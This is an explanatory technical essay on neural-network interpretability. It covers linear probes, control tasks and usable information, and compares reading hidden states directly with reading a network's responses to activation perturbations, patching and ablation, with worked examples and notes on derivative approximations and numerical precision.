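# Reading what a neural network stores from its response to internal perturbation

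## Hidden states, probes and perturbations

A trained neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate vectors. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, have two broad ways to find out what information these vectors carry. They can record a vector and try to predict some property of the input from it, or they can change the vector while the network is running and compare the outcome with that of an unchanged run. The second method takes more work, but it gives evidence about whether the network uses the information, which recording alone does not.

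In the sentence "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the missing verb should be "locks" rather than "lock" because its subject is "boy", even though the nearest noun, "keys", is plural. A network that gets such verbs right must somehow carry the subject's number (singular or plural) from "boy" to the blank. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used sentences of this kind in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* to study BERT, an older language model that predicts missing words.

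### Inside a forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, the input text is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token starts as a vector. Each layer then updates these vectors. The vector at one layer and position, for one input, is called a hidden state, or activation.

A layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Leaving out some normalisation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update in this form:

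state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately, while attention carries information from one position to another. Both add their outputs to a running sum at each position, called the residual stream. What an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the state into one score, a logit, for each word in the vocabulary, and the logits determine the model's probabilities.

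Each attention head computes three smaller vectors from the state at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions it can see, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. In language models that generate text from left to right, the keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the software caches them and reuses them for each new token. Within a single pass, a change to one token's state can reach later tokens only through keys and values. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports a direct check in which blocking later positions from attending to the perturbed stretch of text after layer 6 removed the perturbation from those positions exactly.

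Freezing a network means holding its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, at their final values. Any difference between two runs then comes from the input, the experimenter's change or numerical noise. A perturbation is a change to the activations or the input during a forward pass, with the weights frozen, so editing the weights is a different kind of experiment. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a comparison of memory research on brains and on language models, lists weights, temporary activations, context and external memory as things that researchers can change separately.

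### Reading a state with a probe

Direct readout predicts a property from an unperturbed hidden state, usually with a probe. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, define a probe as a supervised model that relates a system's activations to features which the researcher has defined independently of the system. For the number of the subject, the researcher runs thousands of sentences through the frozen network, saves the state at the blank in some layer, labels each state singular or plural, and fits

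p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the state, p holds the predicted probabilities of the two labels, and softmax is the function that turns raw scores into probabilities. Training changes only W and b. It lowers the cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the probe gives less probability to the correct label. As Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, note, this is a convex problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

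A probe has to be scored on examples it did not train on, which takes some care with language models because states from the same text resemble each other. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a typical arrangement to test a probe that predicts whether a state from a run with written-out reasoning would produce the right answer if copied into a run without reasoning. It divides the questions into five groups and scores each group with a probe trained on the other four, so no probe is scored on a reasoning chain from its training data. For one of the models, LLaMA 3.1 8B, only 17% of the states produced the right answer on average, so a probe that always predicted failure would be right about 83% of the time. The paper therefore reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly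 chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing however rare the positives are.

A linear probe's score measures how well a linear function can read a property from a layer, not how much information about the property the layer holds. Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes along the depth of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and found that the error in predicting the image's class fell almost monotonically, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. No layer can add information about the image that the layer before it lacked, so the error fell because the later layers put the information into a form that a linear function can use. A failed linear probe does not show that a property is absent either, because the property may be there in a nonlinear form, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

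A stronger probe would find it, but could also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, kept that label wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe on these labels as well as the real ones. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to memorise the labels. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Their results for part-of-speech tagging on states from ELMo, a language model of the time, were as follows.

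| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The MLP gains 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 points on the meaningless one. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's first two layers differently. The first layer had higher tagging accuracy (97.2 against 96.6), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words.

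The method's weakness is its assumption that random labels cannot already be in the representation, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. A control label is a fixed function of the word, so a state that identifies the word contains all the information the control task needs, and high control accuracy is not necessarily due to the probe. Control tasks are still used. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels across whole sequences and kept the probe's capacity and training budget the same. On a parity task, the control probes averaged between .4980 and .5020, against a baseline of .5000, while the real probes scored at least .9997.

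Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes two camps. One favors minimal probes, so that success can be credited to the representation. The other favors the most expressive probe available, since a weak one underestimates the information. Ivanova and her coauthors base the choice on the researcher's purpose, which seems right. Limiting the probe makes sense when testing whether the next layer could easily use a property, but not when testing whether the property is predictable at all.

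### Changing a state and recording the response

Let h be the hidden state at a chosen place, d the perturbation, and F everything the network does from there to the quantity that the experimenter records. The response is

R(d) = F(h + d) − F(h)

For the sentence about the boy, h might be the state at the blank in a middle layer, and F(h) the difference log p("locks") − log p("lock"). F also depends on the states at the other positions and their keys and values, so it would generally be a different function for the same h in another sentence. For a very small d, the response is close to the Jacobian (the matrix of first derivatives of F) times d.

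The response should be exactly zero when d = 0, but in practice it sometimes is not. In the replay checks in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, the default attention software did not always reproduce stored activations within the preset tolerance. With a more explicit attention computation, two separate processes matched each other exactly in the audited trials, but both still differed from the original recordings. Both terms of R(d) should therefore come from the same software with the same settings.

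The first of the experimenter's four choices is the site of the perturbation, which consists of a layer, one or more positions, and possibly a single component such as an attention head. Perturbing the input is a special case. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) shows that this case is restrictive because a change to the input can produce only the internal changes that the earlier layers are able to generate. A direct change to a hidden state avoids this limit, but it can create an off-distribution state, one that ordinary inputs would rarely or never produce.

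The direction and size of a perturbation both affect what the response shows. Random noise tests how stable the computation is in general, while a chosen direction, such as the weight vector of a probe, tests a specific idea about what the state encodes. To see the effect of size, Ren and his coauthors added Gaussian noise to the activations of an image classifier and ran it many times on the same picture. A typical picture of a horse kept its label in most runs even at a noise scale of 0.2, while the label of an unusual one began changing to "bird" or "airplane" at lower scales. At very large scales, the predictions no longer depended on the picture and reflected only a bias of the network.

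The experimenter's last choice is what to record, and the result can depend on it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) includes an exploratory experiment on a language model that mentions several candidate answers while it reasons. Just before the model mentioned one candidate, the experimenters replaced its state with the state that had preceded a mention of another. In 70% of cases, the next candidate the model mentioned was the one associated with the swapped-in state. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without intervention. An experimenter who recorded only the final answer would have concluded that the state had little or no effect.

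Perturbations come in three common kinds.

An additive perturbation replaces the hidden state h with h + αv, where v is a unit vector and α sets the strength. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) uses this form and records the change in the log-probability margin between a desired answer and a contrasting one. Subtracting the unperturbed margin makes prompts comparable even when the model is initially much surer of some answers than others. Repeating the measurement on related and unrelated prompts reveals side effects.

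Ablation removes a whole component or a single direction. For a component, the experimenter sets its output to zero or to an average value. For a direction w, the usual formula is h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, which removes only the part of h that lies along w. Any replacement is an arbitrary choice, so it helps to try more than one. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) tested models that reason about images through special "slots" in the sequence, replacing the slots' contents with zeros, with random noise and with a fixed vector. Accuracy moved by at most 0.027 in any of six settings, so the contents seem to have mattered little under all three replacements.

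Patching replaces a state with the corresponding state from a run on another input, called the donor. The donor could be "the boys with the keys ___ the door", which differs from the original only in the number of the subject. A patched state comes from a real input, so it is less artificial than a zero vector, but the states around it come from a different sentence. All of these interventions fit the formula for R(d), with d = h(donor) − h for patching and d = −h for setting a whole state to zero.

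### Three questions about one sentence

A probe tests whether the grammatical number of the subject can be decoded from the state at the blank. If the probe labels new sentences correctly and passes the controls, the state contains this information in a form the probe can extract. The same procedure might work just as well for the number of "keys", even though the correct verb form does not depend on it.

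It takes an intervention to find out whether the network uses the subject's number. Canby and colleagues describe one that starts from a probe. The experimenter edits the state until it encodes "plural", feeds it into the next layer, lets the forward pass finish and compares the new prediction with the original. If "lock" becomes more likely than "locks", the network was using the subject's number at that point, provided the edit changed nothing else important. An unchanged prediction is weaker evidence that the network wasn't using it, because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a second copy of the information or another pathway may have preserved the behaviour. It is now well documented that a network may not use information that a probe can decode. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), for instance, ablating features that mattered to a truthfulness probe but not to the model's behaviour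 flipped at most 6% of outputs, compared with up to 27% for features that mattered to both.

Response readout tries to recover the subject's number from the network's response to a perturbation, without observing h. A researcher might add the same fixed d at the blank in thousands of sentences, record how the probabilities of a hundred verbs shift each time, and train a reader to tell singular from plural subjects by those shifts alone. This works only if d has different effects in the two kinds of sentence. It may fail even when the network depends heavily on the number. If the effect of d and the effect of the number simply add up in F, the subtraction in R(d) cancels the number out.

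Success would show only that disturbing the later computation has different effects in the two kinds of sentence, not that the number decides the verb. It would not show that h stores the number either, because F can also access the word "boy" through attention.

### From probes to interventions

Probes came first. Ivanova and her coauthors trace the idea to neuroscience, where researchers were training classifiers on brain activity in the early 2000s. Alain and Bengio brought linear probes to deep image networks in 2016 and compared them to thermometers, which take readings in many places without affecting what they measure. Over the next few years, researchers used probes to build a long catalogue of what representations contain, mostly for language. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019, as researchers were beginning to ask how much of that catalogue came from the probes rather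 than the representations.

Better controls could not show whether a network used what a probe found, so some researchers turned to interventions. According to Barez and colleagues, Giulianelli and colleagues were the first to steer a network's behaviour with a trained probe, in 2018. In 2020 Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis, a technique for separating the paths along which a cause has its effect, to gender bias in language models. Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of patching to look for where a model recalls facts. They disrupted the subject of a factual statement with noise, restored single hidden states from a clean run, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. Averaged over 1,000 statements, the effect was strong in the last layers at the final token, as expected, and also in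 the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which was new. Many readers took the second site to be where the model stores facts. *From Observation to Intervention* cautions that a strong causal effect may instead mark an important step in a process spread over many components.

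## What a response can reveal that one activation cannot

With the weights frozen, a response depends only on the network's internal state at the time of the perturbation and on the perturbation itself. Let c stand for everything that the later layers read besides the hidden state h, such as cached keys and values. The response defined earlier then becomes

R(d) = F(h + d, c) − F(h, c)

For a given d, only h and c vary between inputs, so a response cannot contain information about the input that h and c lack. It can still be more useful than a probe, because a probe usually receives h without c and may be too simple to perform a computation that the later layers already perform.

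### The limit on any response

Information theory gives this limit an exact form. Suppose the property of interest, Y, is the grammatical number of the subject. Its entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the network, and equals one bit if singular and plural subjects are equally common. The mutual information between Y and a representation X is the average reduction in uncertainty that comes from knowing X:

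I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied a standard theorem about this quantity, the data-processing inequality, to probes. For any function g,

I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Computing something from X can lose information about Y but never add any. Here X is the full state (h, c), and g is the computation that turns it into a response. If the full state reduces uncertainty about Y by 0.6 bits, no response can reduce it by more, and neither can a thousand responses to different perturbations, because together they are still a function of the same state.

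The argument assumes that the researcher chose d without using Y. Patching can easily break this assumption. If a researcher gives plural sentences a plural donor and singular sentences a singular one, the responses may separate the two groups even in a network that has discarded the subject's number, because the donor supplied that information. A fixed d avoids this problem, as does random noise drawn independently of Y.

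Pimentel and colleagues also showed that if no two sentences produce the same vectors, BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, so we learn about language rather than about BERT when we measure that amount. Later work supports their assumption for newer models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts lead to different states at the last token, and that training preserves this property. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets all the conditions for such a proof, so its last-layer states determine the text, and the hard part is computing the text from them efficiently.

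This weakens the idea that a probe fails because it receives only part of the state. At the end of a prompt, one vector may already determine, in principle, everything the prompt determines. The idea fits earlier positions better. In a left-to-right model, the state at "boy" cannot depend on later words, but a response recorded at the blank can depend on the whole sentence.

### Usable information

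A measure of information that gives the same value for a sentence and a network's representation of it is little help in choosing between two ways of reading the network. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers needed a rigorous measure of how easily a reader can extract information. They mentioned one possible candidate, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues had just proposed in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020).

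Xu and colleagues start from encryption. An intercepted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. To anyone else it is nearly worthless. They therefore define information relative to a set of predictors V, for example all linear probes. The conditional V-entropy, H_V(Y | X), is the lowest average of −log p(Y) that any predictor in V can achieve when it receives X. Usable information, or V-information, is the improvement over the best prediction without X:

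I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Every predictor in V must be allowed to ignore X, so this difference is never negative. The definition reduces to ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, it reduces to the variance of Y multiplied by R², the share of that variance that a linear regression explains.

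Usable information can increase with processing, so it does not obey the data-processing inequality. Decrypting a message does not increase its mutual information with the sender's plans, but it raises the usable information from almost zero to whatever a reader can get from the plain text. The linear probes on ResNet-50 improved with depth for the same reason.

Even strong probes can fall well short of the theoretical limit. Pimentel and colleagues trained deep MLPs to predict parts of speech from multilingual BERT's states in eleven languages, and kept the best of 50 for each estimate. They also made estimates using each word's fastText vector, which is the same wherever the word occurs. They assumed that a BERT state determines the word, and therefore its fastText vector, so the state must contain at least as much information about the part of speech. Yet the estimate was lower for BERT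 in six of the eleven languages. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about the part of speech was 0.36 with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning to map states to words with a limited training set. A response readout can outperform a good probe for the same reason, without containing any more information in the original sense.

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) built a network whose last step could decode information that a linear probe could not. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual final matrix. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on validation examples, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In some runs the embeddings happened to form a circle, which suits modular arithmetic, and the linear probe succeeded too.

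Saurez and colleagues argue that linear probes work on ordinary transformers because the final matrix and the step in which attention heads copy information between positions are both linear. Anything that passes through these maps has to be available in linear form. The argument is nearly true by definition, and it does not cover what the MLPs in the middle layers read, which may be in a nonlinear form.

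### Two worked examples

An associative memory stores pairs of keys and values, and returns a value when it receives the matching key. The simplest kind is a matrix. With two pairs,

S = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

where the keys k₁ and k₂ are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The output for a query q is Sq. Take k₁ = (1, 0), k₂ = (0, 1), v₁ = (2, −1) and v₂ = (0, 3).

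If the current query is k₂, the output is v₂ = (0, 3). The query and output would be the same if v₁ were some other vector, so no probe on them can recover v₁. Adding 0.1·k₁ to the query changes the output to (0.2, 2.9). The response is therefore (0.2, −0.1), which is 0.1·v₁, and dividing it by 0.1 gives the stored value exactly.

The response revealed v₁ because it depends on S, which the probe never received. Given S, a linear probe would have found v₁ too, since Sk₁ = v₁. The researcher also had to know k₁. A perturbation in an arbitrary direction u returns a mixture of the two values, (k₁·u)v₁ + (k₂·u)v₂, scaled by the perturbation's size. Overlapping keys also mix the values. If k₁·k₂ = 0.2, adding 0.1·k₁ would return 0.1·(v₁ + 0.2·v₂). Trained memories rarely have perfectly perpendicular keys, so experiments on associative memories must account for this interference.

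In the other example the probe receives the full state. Let h consist of three independent numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

F(h) = h₁·h₂·h₃

The property to predict is the product h₁·h₂, which shows whether h₁ and h₂ agree. Adding 0.5 to h₃ produces the response h₁·h₂·(h₃ + 0.5) − h₁·h₂·h₃ = 0.5·h₁·h₂, which always has the same sign as h₁·h₂. For h = (1, −1, 1), the output moves from −1 to −1.5, and the negative response shows that h₁ and h₂ differ.

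A linear probe on h cannot do this. The product h₁·h₂ has zero correlation with each of the three numbers, so the linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives both answers a probability of 50% for every input. The usable information for linear probes is therefore zero. Other weights can classify three of the four combinations of h₁ and h₂ correctly, but none can classify all four. Adding the unperturbed output as an input doesn't help, because a linear probe would still have to multiply it by h₃.

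Two nonlinear hidden units, however, are enough to compute h₁·h₂. The quantity |h₁ + h₂| is 2 if the numbers agree and 0 if they differ, so |h₁ + h₂| − 1 equals h₁·h₂. Two ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, can compute the absolute value.

| Input to the reader | Property | Linear reader | Small nonlinear reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query q | v₁ | fails | fails |
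| Memory S | v₁ | succeeds | succeeds |
| Response to 0.1·k₁ | v₁ | succeeds | succeeds |
| State h | h₁·h₂ | fails | succeeds |
| Response to 0.5 added to h₃ | h₁·h₂ | succeeds | succeeds |

The form of the perturbation matters too. Flipping the sign of h₃ gives the response −2·h₁·h₂·h₃, which is useless to a reader that does not know h₃. Setting h₃ to +1 produces no response in the half of cases where it was already +1. Adding 0.5 works, but it puts h₃ at 1.5 or −0.5, values it never takes by itself. The size of the step does no harm here because F is linear in h₃, but it could in most networks, which are not linear in this way.

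### What a fair comparison has to match

To show that perturbation itself gives an advantage, a researcher has to rule out both of these explanations. The researcher should either give the direct probe everything that the later computation uses or hold c constant across the examples. In a language model, c can be very large. If the perturbation comes after the last attention layer, c is empty because no later step uses other positions, so a comparison there is easy to interpret.

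The two readers should also be of the same type and train on the same labelled examples. It is better to try both at several sizes than at one small size, because the product example shows how much a linear reader can miss. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* uses this approach for a different problem. It reconstructs a layer's input from its output with a linear decoder, then with progressively wider nonlinear ones. For layers that compress their input, the wider decoders kept recovering more, so the paper treats each score as a lower bound. The comparison between trained and random weights depended less on decoder size, with the same sign for the linear and the widest decoder in 18 of 20 cases.

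If the advantage of a response disappears as the probe grows, the later layers were doing computation that the smaller probe could not. The advantage may instead disappear when the probe receives more of the state, which means the response was carrying information from parts of the state that the probe lacked. Larger probes need more data, because the error in estimating usable information shrinks with the number of examples but grows with the complexity of the predictors, as Xu and colleagues show. A large probe that overfits could make a response look better than it is.

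There is also a direct way to measure what a response adds. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use a conditional version of the definition, which for this purpose becomes

I_V(R → Y | h) = H_V(Y | h) − H_V(Y | h, R)

In practice, the researcher trains one reader on h and another on h together with R, then compares their cross-entropy on new examples. In the product example, the difference is one bit for linear readers and zero for a small nonlinear reader.

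The comparison should also account for compute. A readout based on fifty perturbations needs fifty extra forward passes per example, and it gets fifty extra measurements from them. A probe on the unperturbed states of the later layers is a sensible baseline, because those states already contain the results of much of the same computation.

### What ordinary activations leave open

So far we have assumed that F is known. A researcher who has only recordings of activations and outputs has to infer F from the cases that happened to occur.

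Suppose two coordinates of an activation, x₁ and x₂, are equal on every prompt, and the output always equals their common value. The network might be computing x₂, x₁, or their average. If a researcher raises x₁ by 1 and leaves x₂ alone, the output will change by 0, 1, or 0.5, respectively. The function x₂ + 100·(x₁ − x₂) fits the recordings equally well, and would give a change of 100. More prompts of the same kind cannot distinguish these functions, because x₁ − x₂ is zero on all of them.

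In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands, each with its own direction. Researchers often select a feature because its strength varies with some behaviour on ordinary prompts, then intervene by strengthening or removing it. The proposition concerns whether the evidence used to select the feature determines the effect of the intervention.

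Let Δ be the edit, which may differ between prompts, and let u be its average. The first-order effect of the edit is α, the average of Δ·∇F over prompts, where ∇F is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Let W be the span of all differences between activations that occur. The proposition states that if u is not in W, the recordings are compatible with every real value of α.

The proof constructs the alternatives. Choose an activation x₀ that occurs and a vector z perpendicular to W, and define

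F*(x) = F(x) + z·(x − x₀)

For any activation x that occurs, x − x₀ lies in W, so the added term is zero and F* gives the same output as F. Every correlation, significance test and probe weight computed from the recordings therefore stays the same. But the gradient becomes ∇F + z, which shifts α by u·z. Let z be t times the component of u orthogonal to W. The shift is then t times the squared length of that component, and t can be any number. The effect of a finite edit shifts by the same amount. Assuming that F is smooth does not help, because the added term has no curvature.

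The proposition has two limits. First, it requires a set of candidate functions that is closed under adding functions of this form, whereas a researcher who has the weights has only one F and can compute its gradient with a single backward pass per prompt. Second, the result depends on how much of the space the activations cover. If they vary in every direction, W is the whole space and the proposition leaves nothing undetermined. Small samples cover far less. In the evaluation by Guo and colleagues, each group had at most eleven prompts, so W had at most ten dimensions, and the typical steering edit lay almost entirely outside it.

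Their measurements on four pairs of language model and autoencoder suggest that the gap is large in practice. For features that an observational importance test had selected, the median first-order effect was between 2.8% and 4.6% of the probe's coefficient. When they ablated single features, gradients predicted the sign of the change in 91–97% of the cases with any effect, while the probe predicted it in 17–35%. The probe did poorly partly because it read only the final position, and a prediction of zero counted as a wrong sign. On GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, around a third of the selected features had a noticeable effect although the probe implied almost none, usually because the feature was never active at that position.

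Directions in which activations vary only slightly cause a related problem, which Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse for linear regression probes. Along each principal direction of the activations, the fitted weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance with the target, σ² the variance along that direction, n the number of examples and λ the strength of ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights. A direction unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it by chance. Without the penalty, its weight is typically about 1/(σ√n) for a target with standard deviation 1. With 8,000 examples, this is 0.011 if σ = 1 and 1.1 if σ = 0.01, so the probe puts a hundred times more weight on the direction that hardly varies.

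Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with a probe for people's birth years. They swapped the components of two people's activations along the probe's direction and checked whether the predicted decade moved towards the other person's. The squared error was 13.7 with the unregularised probe, the same as with no intervention, and 7.1 with the best ridge probe. However, they had chosen the ridge penalty using intervention results, so observation alone did not produce that improvement. The unregularised probe also failed in a small transformer where they used every possible sequence of up to eight tokens, which ruled out sampling noise. The network evidently had directions that carried some information about the target but did not affect its output.

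An intervention settles such questions only if the researcher knows what it changed. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, consider two quantities, A and B, with means of zero, variances of 1 and 2, and a covariance of 1. Both B = A + noise and A = B/2 + noise fit the data. Setting B to 5 should leave A unchanged if A causes B, and should raise the average of A to 2.5 if B causes A. But if A changed, someone convinced that A causes B could object that the experimenter must have intervened on A as well, and no experiment could then refute them.

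Researchers know exactly which values they edited in a network. But an edit they describe as changing whether the subject is singular or plural may also have changed other things.

### Activations, caches and weights

The response in the memory example would have been 0.1·v₁ whether S was a weight matrix or a temporary state that the network built while reading the prompt. Successfully reading information from a response therefore does not show where the network holds it.

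The current activation, h, belongs to one position and layer, whereas cached keys and values, or the running state of a recurrent network, remain available while the network processes later tokens. To test whether this stored state, c, affects the response, a researcher can insert the same h into two different contexts and apply the same perturbation, d. Any difference between the responses must come from c.

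A fact stored in the frozen weights, such as the capital of France, is a constant with no entropy, so the data-processing limit does not restrict what a response can reveal about it. Researchers can turn stored facts into a variable by asking about many entities. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) uses a "fact probe", which is trained to predict an entity's attribute from the state at the entity's token, and an "answer probe" at the final position of the question. In terms of mutual information, a state that identifies the entity already determines the attribute, even if the network has not yet retrieved it. But a probe tested on entities outside its training set usually cannot supply the missing fact itself, so if it succeeds, the network has probably used its weights to write the attribute, or something closely related, into the state.

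A perturbation at the same token can bring out the fact earlier, but this does not show that h contained the fact in usable form, because the later layers may retrieve it during the perturbed run. If a response stays the same after the researcher clears the cache and resets any recurrent state, it must come from the current activation, the weights and the perturbation. If it also stays the same when h changes, as it does in the memory example for any query, it must come from the weights and the perturbation alone.

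## Linear and finite-difference approximations of a response

In the associative memory above, doubling the perturbation doubles the response, because the output is linear in the query. Trained networks contain nonlinear steps, so this proportionality holds only approximately and for small perturbations. Researchers still rely on it because one derivative calculation can replace thousands of separate runs.

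### The Taylor expansion

Suppose that F returns a single number, such as the difference between two log-probabilities. If F is smooth near h, Taylor's theorem gives

R(d) = g·d + ½ dᵀHd + Φ(d)

where g is the gradient of F at h, H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), and Φ(d) is the remainder. The term g·d is the linear response. If F returns several numbers, it becomes Jd, where J is the Jacobian. Halving d halves the linear term but quarters the term with the Hessian, which is therefore the leading error for small perturbations.

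Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, bound the remainder. If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance between h and h + d, then

|Φ(d)| ≤ L₃‖d‖³/6

They estimated L₃ from three points along the path of each perturbation, and the resulting bound held in 82% of cases on GPT-2 and 95% on Gemma-2-2B. Some failures are expected because three points can easily miss where the Hessian changes fastest. On GPT-2, the typical L₃ fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, which makes sense because a late perturbation passes through fewer nonlinear steps. L₃ showed no such trend on Gemma.

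The Taylor expansion requires a smooth function. GELU and SiLU, the activation functions in many language models, are smooth, and so is the softmax in attention, but ReLU is not smooth at zero. When a ReLU unit's input is −1, its output and all its derivatives are zero, so a Taylor expansion of any order predicts that the output will stay at zero. Raising the input by 3 actually changes the output to 2.

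### What a derivative costs

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a stack of layers is the product of the layers' Jacobians. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, writes the Jacobian of an ordinary layer as DW, where W is the weight matrix and D is a diagonal matrix of the activation function's slope at each neuron. One example is a network with one input and two hidden layers of two neurons each. At an input of 0.5, the derivatives of the four neurons with respect to the input are 0.740, −0.238, 0.464 and 0.073. Raising the input by 0.01 should therefore raise the first neuron by about 0.0074 and lower the second by about 0.0024.

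A researcher rarely needs the full Jacobian. The Jacobian-vector product Jd gives the linear response of every recorded quantity to one perturbation d. Software computes it during the forward pass by carrying d through the layers alongside the activations, which in total takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

A vector-Jacobian product, wᵀJ, gives the linear response of one combination of the recorded outputs, weighted by w, to every possible perturbation of the state. Computing it takes a forward pass and then a backward pass. With frozen weights, the backward pass takes about as much compute as the forward pass, but the software has to keep the intermediate activations in memory. When F returns one number, the result is the gradient, and the same backward pass gives it for every layer and position.

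Jacobian-vector products suit experiments with few perturbations and many recorded quantities, while vector-Jacobian products suit the reverse. A full Jacobian takes a lot of computation with either method. In Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the Jacobian from one state to the logits takes 4,096 Jacobian-vector products or about 128,000 vector-Jacobian products. Methods that average full Jacobians over many contexts compute the average once and then reuse it.

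### Finite differences and the choice of step

Two ordinary runs can also estimate a derivative, without any software for differentiation. For a unit vector v and a small step ε, the forward difference is

[F(h + εv) − F(h)] / ε

and the central difference, which perturbs the state in both directions, is

[F(h + εv) − F(h − εv)] / 2ε

Let f(t) = F(h + tv), so that f′, f″ and f‴ at t = 0 are the first three derivatives of F at h along v. By Taylor's theorem, the forward difference with step ε differs from f′ by about εf″/2. The f″ terms cancel in the central difference, leaving an error of about ε²f‴/6. Both truncation errors shrink as ε decreases.

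Rounding works against it. A computer stores each number with a relative error of up to u, the rounding unit of its number format. Two values of f can each be wrong by u|f|, so their difference can be wrong by 2u|f|, and dividing by a small ε magnifies this. The total error of the forward difference is at most about

E(ε) = ε|f″|/2 + 2u|f|/ε

Setting the derivative of E to zero gives the best step, at which the two errors are equal:

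ε = 2·√(u|f| / |f″|)

For the central difference, the same calculation gives ε = ∛(3u|f| / |f‴|). The table shows the best step sizes and the remaining errors when f and its derivatives all have size 1.

| Format | u | Forward step | Forward error | Central step | Central error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 0.00000006 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.006 | 0.00002 |
| 16-bit float | 0.0005 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.11 | 0.006 |
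| bfloat16 | 0.004 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.23 | 0.026 |

Many language models run in bfloat16, where even the best forward difference can be off by an eighth. The real error may be larger, because that figure includes only the rounding of the final output, and a network rounds after almost every operation. Rounding can also erase the response or the perturbation itself. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 20 are 0.125 apart, so a logit of 20 may not change when the true response is 0.05. Near 40 the gap is 0.25, so adding 0.1 to an activation of 40 leaves it at 40. A researcher could mistake either result for insensitivity in the network.

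Running the perturbation experiment in 32-bit floats avoids most of this. Since f″ is usually unknown, it is also sensible to try several step sizes and look for a range where the estimate barely changes. The two runs for a central difference, together with the unperturbed run, also give an estimate of the curvature, since f(ε) + f(−ε) − 2f(0) is about ε²f″.

None of this matters much if the researcher wants the response to a large perturbation. The difference between two runs then equals that response, apart from rounding error, and the derivative gives an approximation of it.

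### Thresholds and saturated units

The output of a unit that computes sigmoid(x − 4) rises from 0 to 1 and passes 0.5 at x = 4. At x = 0, the output is 0.018 and the slope is 0.0177. For a step of 4 from there, the linear estimate of the change is 0.0177 × 4 ≈ 0.07. The output actually rises by 0.48, to 0.5, so the linear estimate is too small by a factor of almost seven.

Attention can produce this curve. If a head splits its attention between two positions whose scores differ by 4, the position with the lower score gets a weight of 0.018, and raising that score moves the weight up the sigmoid. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a study of learned interventions, gives the general rule that, to first order in the score, a small attention weight α becomes large only once the score has changed by about log(1/α), which is 4.0 for α = 0.018.

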